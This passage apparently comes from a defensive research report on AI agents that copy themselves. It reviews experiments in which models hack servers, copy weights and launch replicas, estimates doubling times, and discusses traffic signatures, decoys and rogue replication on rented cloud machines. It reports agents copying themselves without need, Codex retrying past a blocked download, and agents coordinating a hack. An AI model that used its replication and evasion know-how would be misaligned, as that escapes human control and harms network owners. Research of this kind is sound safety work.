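*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measured whether agents copy themselves unnecessarily during ordinary work. It tested more than 20 agents that could start extra copies of themselves on a group of servers, and over half tried to copy themselves when the workload put them under pressure. The results show little about how fast an agent could spread, because the agents already had permission to use the servers.

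### Breaking in and installing a model

Air and colleagues were the first to test agents on both breaking into a machine and copying themselves onto it. In their main experiment, the agent and its target ran in separate containers (sealed-off compartments that behave like separate computers) on a GPU server. The target hosted a web application with a planted flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login for the machine, copy its weights and harness over, install the software that runs the model, and check that the new copy answered requests.

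The table shows how far four of the models got with the first target. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
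| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the smaller Qwen model at 33 per cent. Its predecessors, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, never produced a working replica.

Breaking in was the easier part for most of these models. Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but copied the weights in only 8 of 36, so nearly all of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came from copying and installing. Runs that failed late usually did so because the agent had filled its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) or the transfer had timed out. At one gigabit a second, 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to copy, a large part of the 30 to 60 minutes each replication took.

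Refusals lower some of the rates substantially. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a replica in 7 per cent of all runs. Rates that exclude runs with refusals are more relevant to a deliberate release, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

The 81 per cent success rate for Opus 4.6 was for installing a different model. Outsiders can use the Claude and GPT models only through their makers' services, so agents running on them had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Any further spread would depend on Qwen, which succeeded much less often. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models to estimate how well downloadable models might do once they catch up.

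All of the targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a web firewall, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection. Each application also stored a login for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, called such environments "soft jelly in many cases". He expected the results to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The table partly supports this criticism. The better models almost always got in, so the experiment hardly tested their hacking, and their success rates could fall sharply against a well-defended server.

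### A chain of copies

To test whether replicas could copy themselves, Air and colleagues saved the state of a target after a successful run and used it as the attacker in a new one. Replicas of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9 per cent) against a second target. The next generation succeeded in 6 of 94 runs (6 per cent), again leaving out refusals. These replicas broke in during over 90 per cent of runs, more often than the original had, but they usually failed at the copying stage. Because the targets had different flaws, the falling rates don't necessarily mean that replicas get worse with each generation.

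A more realistic test used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. It hacked the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian machine. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The agents didn't have to search for targets because the researchers had set up each machine so that the name target-1 pointed to the next one.

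One successful run is weak evidence of reliability. If each copy had the 33 per cent chance of success measured in the main experiment, about one chain in 27 would get that far. Either this run was lucky or its conditions suited the model better than those in the main experiment.

The chain also grew more slowly than an unrestricted population would. Each machine made only one copy, so there were four replicas after three rounds. If every replica had kept attacking new machines with the same success, there would have been eight.

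### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues gave their worm a longer and more varied test, with 15 seven-day trials on a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and household-type devices. The worm started with no information about the network and had to find the machines and their weaknesses itself. On average, it correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started replicas on 20.4. The longest line of descent had seven generations.

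These counts are more reliable than the worm's own logs. The worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, so Guan and colleagues also probed the machines directly to confirm that it was running on them.

Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In most of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. The worm made up for this through repetition, because other replicas could attack the same machine again. Once it controlled a machine, it launched a replica 88 per cent of the time. Unlike Air and colleagues' agents, the worm had help with this step. The model had struggled to install the worm unaided, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the code, installed what it needed and launched the new copy.

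The worm could also exploit flaws that were not in its model's training data. Three machines had flaws published in April and May 2026, after the training data ended. Using published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. In the epidemic model, each newly published flaw can increase N, the number of vulnerable machines, until the machines' owners install a patch.

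The worm took about five days to reach half the network, an average of roughly three machines a day. Unlike Slammer and Code Red, it grew linearly at first, gaining machines at a steady rate even as the number of replicas rose. At that rate, the number of replicas takes about seven hours to double from one to two and more than two days to double from eight to sixteen.

The model's reasoning time set this pace. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, because even a single action took several: one to draw up a plan, another to check it against earlier failures, another to choose a command, and more to summarise the result and judge whether the attack was making progress. Faster GPUs or a more efficient model would speed up Guan and colleagues' worm, but a faster network connection, which would have helped Slammer, would do little.

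The five-day figure is hard to apply elsewhere because of how the researchers ran the model. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, but the researchers had too few to attach real ones in every trial. Instead, the replicas in all 15 trials sent their requests to a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test networks. Each trial could handle about ten requests at a time, as if the worm had already captured several GPU machines. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the times may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with only one machine that can run the model, since the replicas would have to queue for it.

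The same arrangement may have slowed the worm later on, because capturing a GPU machine in these trials added a replica but no computing power. If more and more replicas had to share a fixed capacity for reasoning, that would explain the linear growth. On a network with many real GPUs, a worm could add reasoning capacity as it spread, and its growth might accelerate.

That would require the worm to install its model as well as its harness. Guan and colleagues tested this separately on machines with real GPUs and gave the worm administrator rights from the start. The worm got both the model and a replica running in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent). On the same machines, it launched a replica that used a model running elsewhere in 30 of 32 attempts.

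The network was also unusually favourable to a worm. Every machine had at least one flaw, each could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The trials therefore measured how quickly an agent can spread through vulnerable machines, but not how long it would take to find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

### Television boxes and other cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman examined whether replication needs data-centre GPUs. Their evidence comes from several separate tests, none of which was a complete replication.

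Each box in the television-box test cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 26-billion-parameter model. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, explains that the researchers divided the model themselves, so that each of the 15 boxes handled two of its layers (successive stages of the calculation). The test showed that very cheap devices can run such a model together, but not that an agent could break into them and set this up.

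In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for an ordinary computer, tried to get a different small model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware. These included a Jetson Nano, a small circuit-board computer, and a PC with a powerful gaming GPU. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of the nine.

The end-to-end test used GLM-5.2, a more capable downloadable model, to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight emulated Android devices. The smaller model reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound because the devices required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security steps.

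As with Opus and Qwen, the model that did the work was different from the model it installed. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

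Their doubling time of days is also a projection. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that an agent needs 300 replies of 300 tokens each to take over a device. At the television boxes' 0.39 tokens a second, generating those 90,000 tokens would take 64 hours, or 2.7 days, not counting the time the model needs to read its instructions and the results of its commands. Each replica of the 26-billion-parameter model occupies 15 boxes, so if the agent took them over one at a time, at 2.7 days each, a new replica would take about 40 days.

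A doubling time of a few days is therefore plausible only if the agent can work out an attack once and repeat it quickly on similar devices, or if a capable enough model fits on fewer devices. The agent may well be able to repeat attacks, because cheap devices often share weaknesses, such as the passwords that Mirai exploited.

AI replicas can also pass on what they have learned, which an ordinary worm's copies cannot do. 量子位 reports that in Zhou and Freeman's tests, notes passed from one generation to the next raised the success rate for installing the model from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. A growth rate measured in the first few generations could therefore underestimate later growth.

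Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, included more than two million such devices at its peak, mainly television boxes and routers. At 15 devices per replica, that would be enough for about 133,000 replicas. Growing to that number from one replica takes 17 doublings, or about ten weeks at four days each. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the devices' combined computing power equals only about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU.

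### From success rates to doubling times

None of these studies measured a doubling time for a freely spreading agent, but Air and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that each replica attacks one target at a time, that an attempt takes a time t, and that it produces a new replica with probability q. Suppose too that no replica is ever shut down and that every new one is as capable as the one that made it. In each round of attempts, the number of replicas grows on average by a factor of 1 + q. After n rounds it has grown by (1 + q)^n, which equals 2 when n is ln 2/ln(1 + q). The doubling time T is therefore

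T = t × ln 2/ln(1 + q)

In the epidemic model, this corresponds to a K of ln(1 + q)/t. The table uses one hour per attempt for t, the upper end of Air and colleagues' range. At 30 minutes, all the doubling times would be half as long.

| What the agent did | Success rate q | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third copy in the chain | 6% | 12 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second copy in the chain | 9% | 8 hours |
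| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first copy | 19% | 4 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, first copy | 33% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 1.2 hours |

The row for Qwen3.6-27B is the most useful because this model copied its own weights and its replicas made further copies. With a doubling time of 2.4 hours, it would spread about half as fast as Mirai did at first. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 48 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 22 to 47 per cent, which gives doubling times between 1.8 and 3.5 hours.

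The 1.2 hours in the last row would apply only to a model that could copy itself as reliably as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. The replicas Opus made would be running Qwen, so the rows for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would be a better guide to their growth.

All of these figures are best read as lower bounds, mainly because the agents already had a suitable target. Suppose that outside a laboratory only one in a hundred machines an agent attacked was vulnerable and had enough GPU memory, and that each attempt still took an hour. The success rate for Qwen3.6-27B would fall from 33 per cent to 0.33 per cent, and its doubling time would rise from 2.4 hours to nearly nine days. An agent that could rule out unsuitable machines in a few seconds would lose much less time. Defences would lower the success rate further, and shutting down replicas would also slow growth.

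Simultaneous attacks could shorten the doubling time. In Guan and colleagues' trials, the A100 GPU that ran Qwen3.6-27B could handle about three requests at once. If each replica attacked three targets at a time without slowing down, the doubling time would fall from 2.4 hours to about one hour. The estimates are therefore lower bounds only for agents that attack one machine at a time.

Guan and colleagues' trials suggest that real spread can be much slower than such an estimate. About 39 per cent of their worm's attempts to exploit a machine led to a replica (44 per cent multiplied by 88 per cent). At one hour per attempt, the epidemic model predicts that the worm would reach half the network in about 11 hours. It took about five days, even though every machine on the network was vulnerable.

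## What traffic a replicating AI agent produces

To make a working copy of itself, an AI agent has to find a machine, examine it, break in, get the model's weights onto it and start the model. It may also exchange information with other replicas. The Slammer worm did everything after the search with one 404-byte packet. An agent needs minutes or hours, and its traffic changes from step to step.

### Finding a target

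Guan and colleagues' worm first scanned the local network, and in flow records this scan looks much like an ordinary worm's. Internal switches can record such a scan, and a network telescope can record a random scan across the internet. An agent that already has a target's address, as Air and colleagues' agents did, produces no traffic at this step.

Unlike copies of Slammer, agents can also share the results of a search for targets. Each new replica of Guan and colleagues' worm received a list of the remaining targets from the replica that launched it. It then reserved a target before attacking, so that two replicas didn't work on the same machine at once. Scanning therefore need not increase in proportion to the number of replicas. Counting infected machines by their probes, which worked for Slammer, could badly undercount agents.

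### Examining the target

The Slammer worm sent its attack without checking what was at the address. An agent studies the machine first, which produces a series of connections between the same two addresses over some minutes, often on several ports. A firewall in front of the target can record these connections, but if they are encrypted, their contents are available only on the server.

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published details of an AI agent's attack on one of its decoys, which posed as a server that connects AI models to outside tools. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent carried out its 94 actions with almost no human help, about one every eight seconds. Within ten seconds it had tried fake cloud credentials and opened a second connection over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a server remotely.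 It then set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, and listed storage and user accounts. A Taiwanese report, *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026), adds that the agent tried five ways of moving test data, switching as soon as one failed.

Flow records would contain very little of this. All the commands in one SSH session travel through a single connection, which gets the same kind of entry however many commands it carries. AWS could count the actions because the decoy received them.

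### Breaking in

Air and colleagues' agents attacked a web application, used it to get a password, and then logged in over SSH. In flow records, this would appear as short web connections followed by an SSH connection from the same address. The attack involves so little data that sampled records could miss it entirely. In complete records, the order of the connections is a useful clue, especially if the address is new to the network. However, an administrator working from a hotel could produce the same pattern.

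Failed attempts also leave traces. When a replica of Guan and colleagues' worm failed to compromise a machine, other replicas tried it again. Over several days, such a machine would receive connections from more and more neighbours that had rarely contacted it before. The replicas also shared the passwords they found, so one stolen account could appear in logins from several machines. That pattern would be visible in login logs but not in flow records, which don't include account names.

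### Moving the weights

A replicating agent's traffic differs most from a worm's at this step. The file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is 119 gigabytes, about 295 million times the size of the Slammer worm. The table shows how long each item would take to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

| What crosses the network | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 3 millionths of a second |
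| A harness without a model | 10 megabytes (assumed) | 0.08 seconds |
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 8 gigabytes | about 1 minute |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 gigabytes | 3.6 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes |

The sizes of the two smaller models are estimates based on one byte per parameter, roughly the ratio for the 119-gigabyte file. Some versions of a model use two bytes per parameter and others use half a byte, so the real sizes could be double or half these estimates.

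Including the packets that infected nothing, Slammer sent about 57,000 packets, or 23 megabytes, for each new victim early in the outbreak. An agent copying 119 gigabytes sends about 5,000 times as much data, but all of it goes to one address, while Slammer's packets went to about 57,000. A rule that counts the addresses a machine contacts would therefore catch Slammer but miss the copy. A rule that looks for large transfers between two machines would catch the copy, but it would miss Slammer.

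Air and colleagues' agents used three common Linux tools for direct copying: rsync, scp, and tar sent through SSH. If an agent used a stolen SSH login, all three would normally appear in flow records as a long connection to the SSH port, with nearly all the data going one way. Recording equipment often splits a long connection into several entries, so the analyst's software has to add them up to detect a 119-gigabyte transfer.

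Smaller models weaken this signal. An 8-gigabyte transfer is unremarkable on many office networks. The signal could be smaller still on household devices, because a replica can be split among them. In Anthropic's television-box test, a 26-billion-parameter model was spread over 15 boxes. At one byte per parameter, each box would need about 1.7 gigabytes, roughly as much as an hour of streamed television.

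If the new machine downloads the model from a **public download site** such as Hugging Face, no large transfer passes between the old replica and the new one. The name-lookup log may contain the site's name, and the site can record which addresses downloaded which model, but those records also include everyone else who downloaded it. Air and colleagues observed the use of public download sites most often with Claude Opus 4.6.

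**Borrowed models** let most replicas avoid the large transfer of model weights. In Guan and colleagues' design, a replica on a machine without a GPU sends its requests to a model on another hacked machine. Suppose that attacking one target takes 300 requests, each carrying 20,000 tokens of instructions and earlier results at about four bytes a token. The replica would then send 24 megabytes per target, which is a five-thousandth of the size of the weights and about what Slammer sent per victim.

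These requests might still stand out, because they would go to the same GPU server for hours, and a camera or printer has no obvious reason to contact one. The malicious agent that Fadilpašić describes searches other people's machines for exposed models to hijack, so similar traffic could also pass between organisations, and their internet providers could record it.

### Starting the model

Once the weights have arrived, the agent has to install software to run the model. Air and colleagues' agents used vLLM, a common program for this purpose, and then sent the new replica a test question. The installation may appear in flow records as another download from a public software site. If the test question comes from another machine, the records also contain a short connection to a previously closed port.

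The clearer signs are on the machine itself, where security software can detect the new process and the busy GPU. A cloud company may also be able to measure the load on a GPU it rents out. A scanning worm doesn't need a GPU, because its code runs on any machine it can infect.

### Coordinating with other replicas

Copies of the Slammer worm never contacted each other, but Guan and colleagues' replicas used a service to reserve targets and a shared store for stolen passwords. This coordination would appear on a network as small, repeated connections between infected machines, or from all of them to the same few machines. Internal sensors could record these connections, and an analyst who had confirmed one infected machine could follow its connections to find others. But the traffic resembles that of ordinary monitoring software, which also makes small, regular connections.

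Agents may also communicate through a website. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. In flow records, posting to a website looks like ordinary browsing, but if the site is public, anyone can read the posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers searched for agents' odd names and repeated phrases and traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Nobody has independently confirmed much of this, and most of the finds are a handful of posts.

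| Step | What flow records contain | Where a sensor could record it | Compared with a scanning worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | many short connections, some failed; nothing if the agent has an address | internal switches; telescopes if the search is random | similar when the agent scans, but replicas can share results |
| Examining it | repeated connections between two machines, often on several ports | target's firewall and server logs | Slammer skipped this step |
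| Breaking in | a little web traffic, then a login | target's firewall; login logs | varies by target, while a worm repeats the same attack |
| Moving the weights | up to 119 gigabytes to one machine, or a large public download | both networks; the download site | thousands of times more data, far fewer addresses |
| Starting the model | perhaps a software download and a newly open port | mainly the machine itself; the cloud company | no equivalent |
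| Coordinating | small, repeated connections, or visits to a website | internal switches; the website | none for Slammer; Mirai reported to a central server |

### Which signals would last

Air and colleagues give four reasons why the signs of replication they list may be hard to use. Two are that the agents used no fixed transfer method and that each replica had different folders, scripts and settings. These make it harder to write rules for security software on the machine, but matter less for flow records, which contain none of those details. The other two reasons, which affect network monitoring directly, are that large model transfers are routine in machine learning and that new copies can appear faster than people can investigate and remove them.

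Guan and colleagues observed three other signs: connections back to the worm on unusual ports, SSH keys inserted automatically so that it could log in again, and stolen passwords reused across machines. Flow records alone would show only the first. They caution that all three are by-products of a prototype they did not design to hide, and such signatures can change.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect attacking agents' signatures to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks and to go out of date sooner. Agents that adapt to each target may not repeat themselves often enough for defenders to learn a pattern. This is mainly a forecast, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know very little about how such agents behave in practice.

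Some signals, however, follow from what replication requires. A designer can choose a different port, but a replica that runs its own model has to get the weights from somewhere. The transfer can be smaller or come from a different place, but a replica can avoid it only by using a model on another machine, and then its requests have to cross the network. Defenders probably have more to gain from monitoring this required traffic than from cataloguing the details of one prototype.

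According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts argue that an agent copying hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, pointed out that copying a large model is very different from copying a small worm. The obvious reply is Air and colleagues' point about routine model transfers.

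Each side is right about some networks. In an accountancy firm, 119 gigabytes arriving at a machine that normally receives a few documents a day would be easy to notice, but that machine probably couldn't run the model. Most servers that could run it are on networks where engineers copy models every week, so the experts' argument is weakest where large replicas are most likely to run. It is also weak for small models, which don't need a special server or an unusually large transfer.

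### Ten hostile transfers among a million

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a large network operator handles a million benign model-sized transfers and ten hostile ones a day, and its detector flags 99 per cent of the hostile transfers and 0.1 per cent of the benign ones. All four figures are assumptions, and the accuracy assumed for the detector is optimistic. On an average day, the detector would raise 9.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

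If H is the number of hostile transfers, B the number of benign ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

dH/(dH + fB) = 9.9/(9.9 + 1,000), or about 1 per cent

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the operator needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts (168 hours a day) to find the ten hostile transfers. Detecting every hostile transfer would add only one true alarm every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove 900 false alarms a day. To make half the alarms true, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent.

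If alarms also had to pass a second test with the same accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only one false alarm a day would remain, along with 9.8 true ones. In practice the errors would often be related. An engineer who sets up a new GPU server makes a large transfer between two machines that have never communicated, installs vLLM and starts using the GPU heavily, so tests based on any of these signs would tend to raise false alarms at the same time.

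The operator could also watch for a rise in the number of alarms instead of checking each one, as Zou and colleagues' early-warning system did for scanning. If false alarms occur independently and average 1,000 a day, the daily count typically varies by about 32 in either direction. A rise of three times that size would be hard to dismiss as chance, but it would take nearly 100 hostile transfers a day to produce. Legitimate transfers also vary with working hours and product releases, so the number needed would be higher.

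Smaller organisations could check their false alarms more easily. If the million benign transfers were spread evenly over 10,000 organisations, each would have 100 a day and a false alarm about every ten days, which a security team could easily handle. But the share of true alarms would be just as low, and most teams would never have one, so they might stop taking the alarms seriously before a real one came.

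### Telling AI traffic from other traffic

Defenders could discard many false alarms if they could tell which traffic came from an AI agent and whether that agent was hostile. Hostility is difficult to judge because companies' own agents can also trigger security rules. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from June 2026 on the rules that AI coding agents triggered on customers' Windows computers. Rules against stealing passwords and other credentials accounted for 56 per cent of the blocked activity, counted by machine, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs accounted for 29 per cent.

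In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers often use. When Sophos's software blocked the attempt, the agent tried several variations and then a different tool. Sophos says this kind of persistence used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. The agent in AWS's decoy similarly switched between ways of moving data.

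Sophos also uses silent rules, which record activity without blocking it. Of the machines where agents triggered these rules, 34 per cent had triggers in the category for malware communicating with its controller, partly because coding agents make many network calls. These figures come from software on the computers, so they show only indirectly what a network sensor would record. They also measure the mix of rules triggered, not the share of harmless activity that triggered one, so they are not the false-alarm rate f in the formula above.

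Encrypted traffic can still give clues to whether it carries a model's output. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper could often infer the topic of a chatbot conversation from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, because many services send an answer a few words at a time. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the chosen topic, the method could avoid false alarms for many models, but it then found only 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant conversations. A similar method might help defenders find machines exchanging text with a model, but it would also flag employees using chatbots.

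A website operator sees more, because it receives the requests unencrypted. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that distinguished 14 models controlling a web browser by the actions and timings a website recorded. The tasks were harmless, and an agent breaking into a server might behave differently.

The name a program gives itself is poor evidence of what it is. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who searched decoy servers for credentials while rotating through 43 to 473 false names in each run. Many of the names belonged to AI companies' web crawlers, but the operator was running a script. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that agents present cryptographically verifiable identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure. A hostile agent would have no reason to carry one, but if most legitimate agents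 did, defenders could exclude their traffic and have less to examine.

### Decoys for AI attackers

A decoy avoids most of the base-rate problem because it has almost no benign traffic. If a machine with no users receives 119 gigabytes of model weights over a stolen login, the transfer is very unlikely to be an engineer copying a model.

The harder task is distinguishing AI agents from the scripts that attack every exposed machine. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy that tests visitors in two ways. It uses prompt injection, planting instructions that a language model might follow but a simple script would ignore, and it measures how quickly the visitor responds. In trials, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. Most automated attacks on the decoy were also that fast, so a visitor has to pass both tests to count as a confirmed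 AI agent.

The website for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* listed 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. Fourteen, from seven addresses, passed the prompt-injection test, and three (about one in 5.5 million) passed both tests. Although AI attackers may have been that rare, the count is better read as a minimum because it misses agents that ignore the planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. The figures are also a year old, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

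林 reports that MadPot, AWS's decoy network of tens of thousands of sensors, recorded about 689,000 attempts to exploit AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. These counts include attacks by ordinary scripts, so the ninefold rise does not measure how many attackers were AI agents. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, so a new decoy now starts collecting evidence quickly.

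Newer decoys try to identify the attacking model without relying on planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues' system offers fake login keys, but the visitor must first complete steps that reveal something about it, such as naming its model, writing a short explanation of a change it wants to make, or waiting while the server delays a reply. These steps can help identify the visitor because models write differently and harnesses vary in how long they wait. In tests, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time and the right harness out of four 92 per cent. The writing still helped to identify models that the researchers had told to give a false name.

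This could help with an outbreak spread thinly over many organisations. If decoys in several of them recorded the same unusual combination of model and harness within a few days, their operators would have a reason to compare records. A match on a popular model would be much weaker evidence, because many unrelated attackers could be using it. The test results also apply only if the attacker's model is one of the 15 that the system can identify.

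Decoys can also keep an agent occupied while they collect evidence. *Honeyval* (2026) compared decoy websites that use a language model to write replies with one that follows fixed rules. Most attacking agents sent more requests to the sites that used a language model, and on average the decoys cost less to run than the agents attacking them. A decoy that offered a model for others to use could be especially informative about agents that borrow models, because its operator could read every request they sent.

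Inside an organisation's network, a decoy can trigger a response automatically. Schoenhentz (2026), in *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, connected a decoy to a firewall in a deliberately vulnerable test network. When an AI agent first scanned the network, it contacted the decoy, and the firewall blocked the agent's address during that scan. Schoenhentz's company sells the decoy, and the demonstration covers only an agent that scans.

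Fake passwords could catch an agent that does not scan. The operator in hrbrmstr's account stole 53 fake sets of AWS credentials over six days and tried each set on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it, which set off an alarm. A worm that shares stolen passwords among its replicas, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, would share the fake ones too, and any replica that tried one would reveal itself.

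How soon a decoy server would catch a replicator depends on how many real targets surround it. Suppose one in every hundred machines that look suitable to the agents is a decoy, and the agents choose among them at random. They would have a 50 per cent chance of hitting a decoy after 69 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after about 300. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate in the laboratory, those attempts would have produced about 23 and 100 replicas respectively. Some attacking agents can already recognise common open-source decoys, which would increase the number of attempts and replicas made before one is hit.

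## Agents on rented cloud computers

An agent that rents its computers starts each new copy with an account, a payment and a machine image, a saved copy of a whole disk that includes the model weights, the harness and other software. It doesn't need to probe other people's computers, so a network telescope receives nothing from it. Even the large transfer of weights may not appear in the customer's flow records, because the cloud company loads the image from its own storage.

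A rented server usually starts within minutes, compared with the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues' agents needed for each copy. Growth then depends on money and on how many machines the cloud company lets an account start. Large cloud companies limit how many GPUs a new account can use, and they review requests for more.

The effect of money is easy to estimate. Suppose that each replica earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to rent, that the agents need D dollars in hand before they start another, and that they spend their whole surplus on new replicas. The number of replicas then grows at a rate, per day, of

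K = (e − c)/D

and doubles every 0.69 × D/(e − c) days. A machine for one of the smaller models costs about $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. If a replica earns twice its rent and needs a month's rent in hand to start another, the doubling time is 21 days. If it needs only one day's rent, the doubling time is 17 hours. Many cloud companies bill at the end of the month, so a customer who never means to pay needs almost nothing in hand, and only the account's limits slow it down.

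### METR's threat model

The main account of this route is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own. It considers agents that nobody controls, running on a model that has escaped, been stolen or been released for anyone to download. The agents earn money and spend it on computers to run more copies. METR's main example of income is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager and gets a company to pay the wrong account. METR estimated that agents capturing 5 per cent of this fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $1.50 an hour each, about 7,600 small-model replicas could run for a year on $100 million.

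METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. It expected the agents to spread over many small clusters of computers, and thought this would make it impractical for the authorities to shut them down. The authorities would have to find each cluster separately, and agents on the clusters they missed could pay for replacements.

No experiment has tested this feasibility argument from start to finish, though parts of it have some support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites RepliBench as evidence that models can already start cloud machines. Nobody has shown an agent earning enough to pay its own cloud bills for months while cloud companies try to find it.

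### Would large rentals give the agents away?

Sceptics reply that although crime may be hard to stop, payments for computers are much easier to block. Each rental links a machine to an account, a payment and the IP addresses the customer logs in from. Agents leave more of these links as they rent more machines.

Using many small accounts makes each one less conspicuous but requires more identities. At eight machines per account, 7,600 replicas would need 950 accounts, each with a working payment method. Criminals have opened far more accounts than that where checks were light. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (2023) that one group had created over 130,000 accounts on services such as Heroku and GitHub to mine cryptocurrency. At its busiest, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. But many of the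 group's accounts were free or trial accounts with little computing power, and accounts with GPUs are harder to get.

Small clusters can also run only small models. Holding 5 terabytes of model weights would take at least 64 H100 GPUs. At the rates Air and colleagues quote for two H100s, one replica would cost $160 to $256 an hour, or $1.4 million to $2.2 million a year. Every replica would be a large customer, and a cloud company would probably want to know who it was. Air and colleagues likewise expect the most capable models to need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

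Legitimate companies would almost certainly vastly outspend the agents, since single data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. This is a good reason to doubt that rented replicas could compete with the AI industry, but it has little to do with containment. A population of 7,600 replicas would be tiny by the industry's standards but still more than seven times the limit of 1,000 used in the earlier examples.

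Later writing has mostly been about shutdown. A cloud company can switch off any rented machine it has identified, though identifying it is difficult. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore goes too far in claiming that monitoring calls to models and shutting down servers stop working once a system can replicate reliably. The survey argues more persuasively that copies that escape notice and earn money efficiently will replace the others. If cloud companies close the accounts they notice, the remaining replicas will be the ones their methods miss, so a detection rate measured early in an outbreak could be too optimistic later.

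*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a less criminal version, in which a company believes it has shut down its agents but copies keep running. The paper warns that nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved. But if the copies still use the company's own cloud account, the company is paying for them, and its finance department may notice them before any security team does.

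### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company has a good deal of information about its customers without reading their data. Only some of it is network telemetry.

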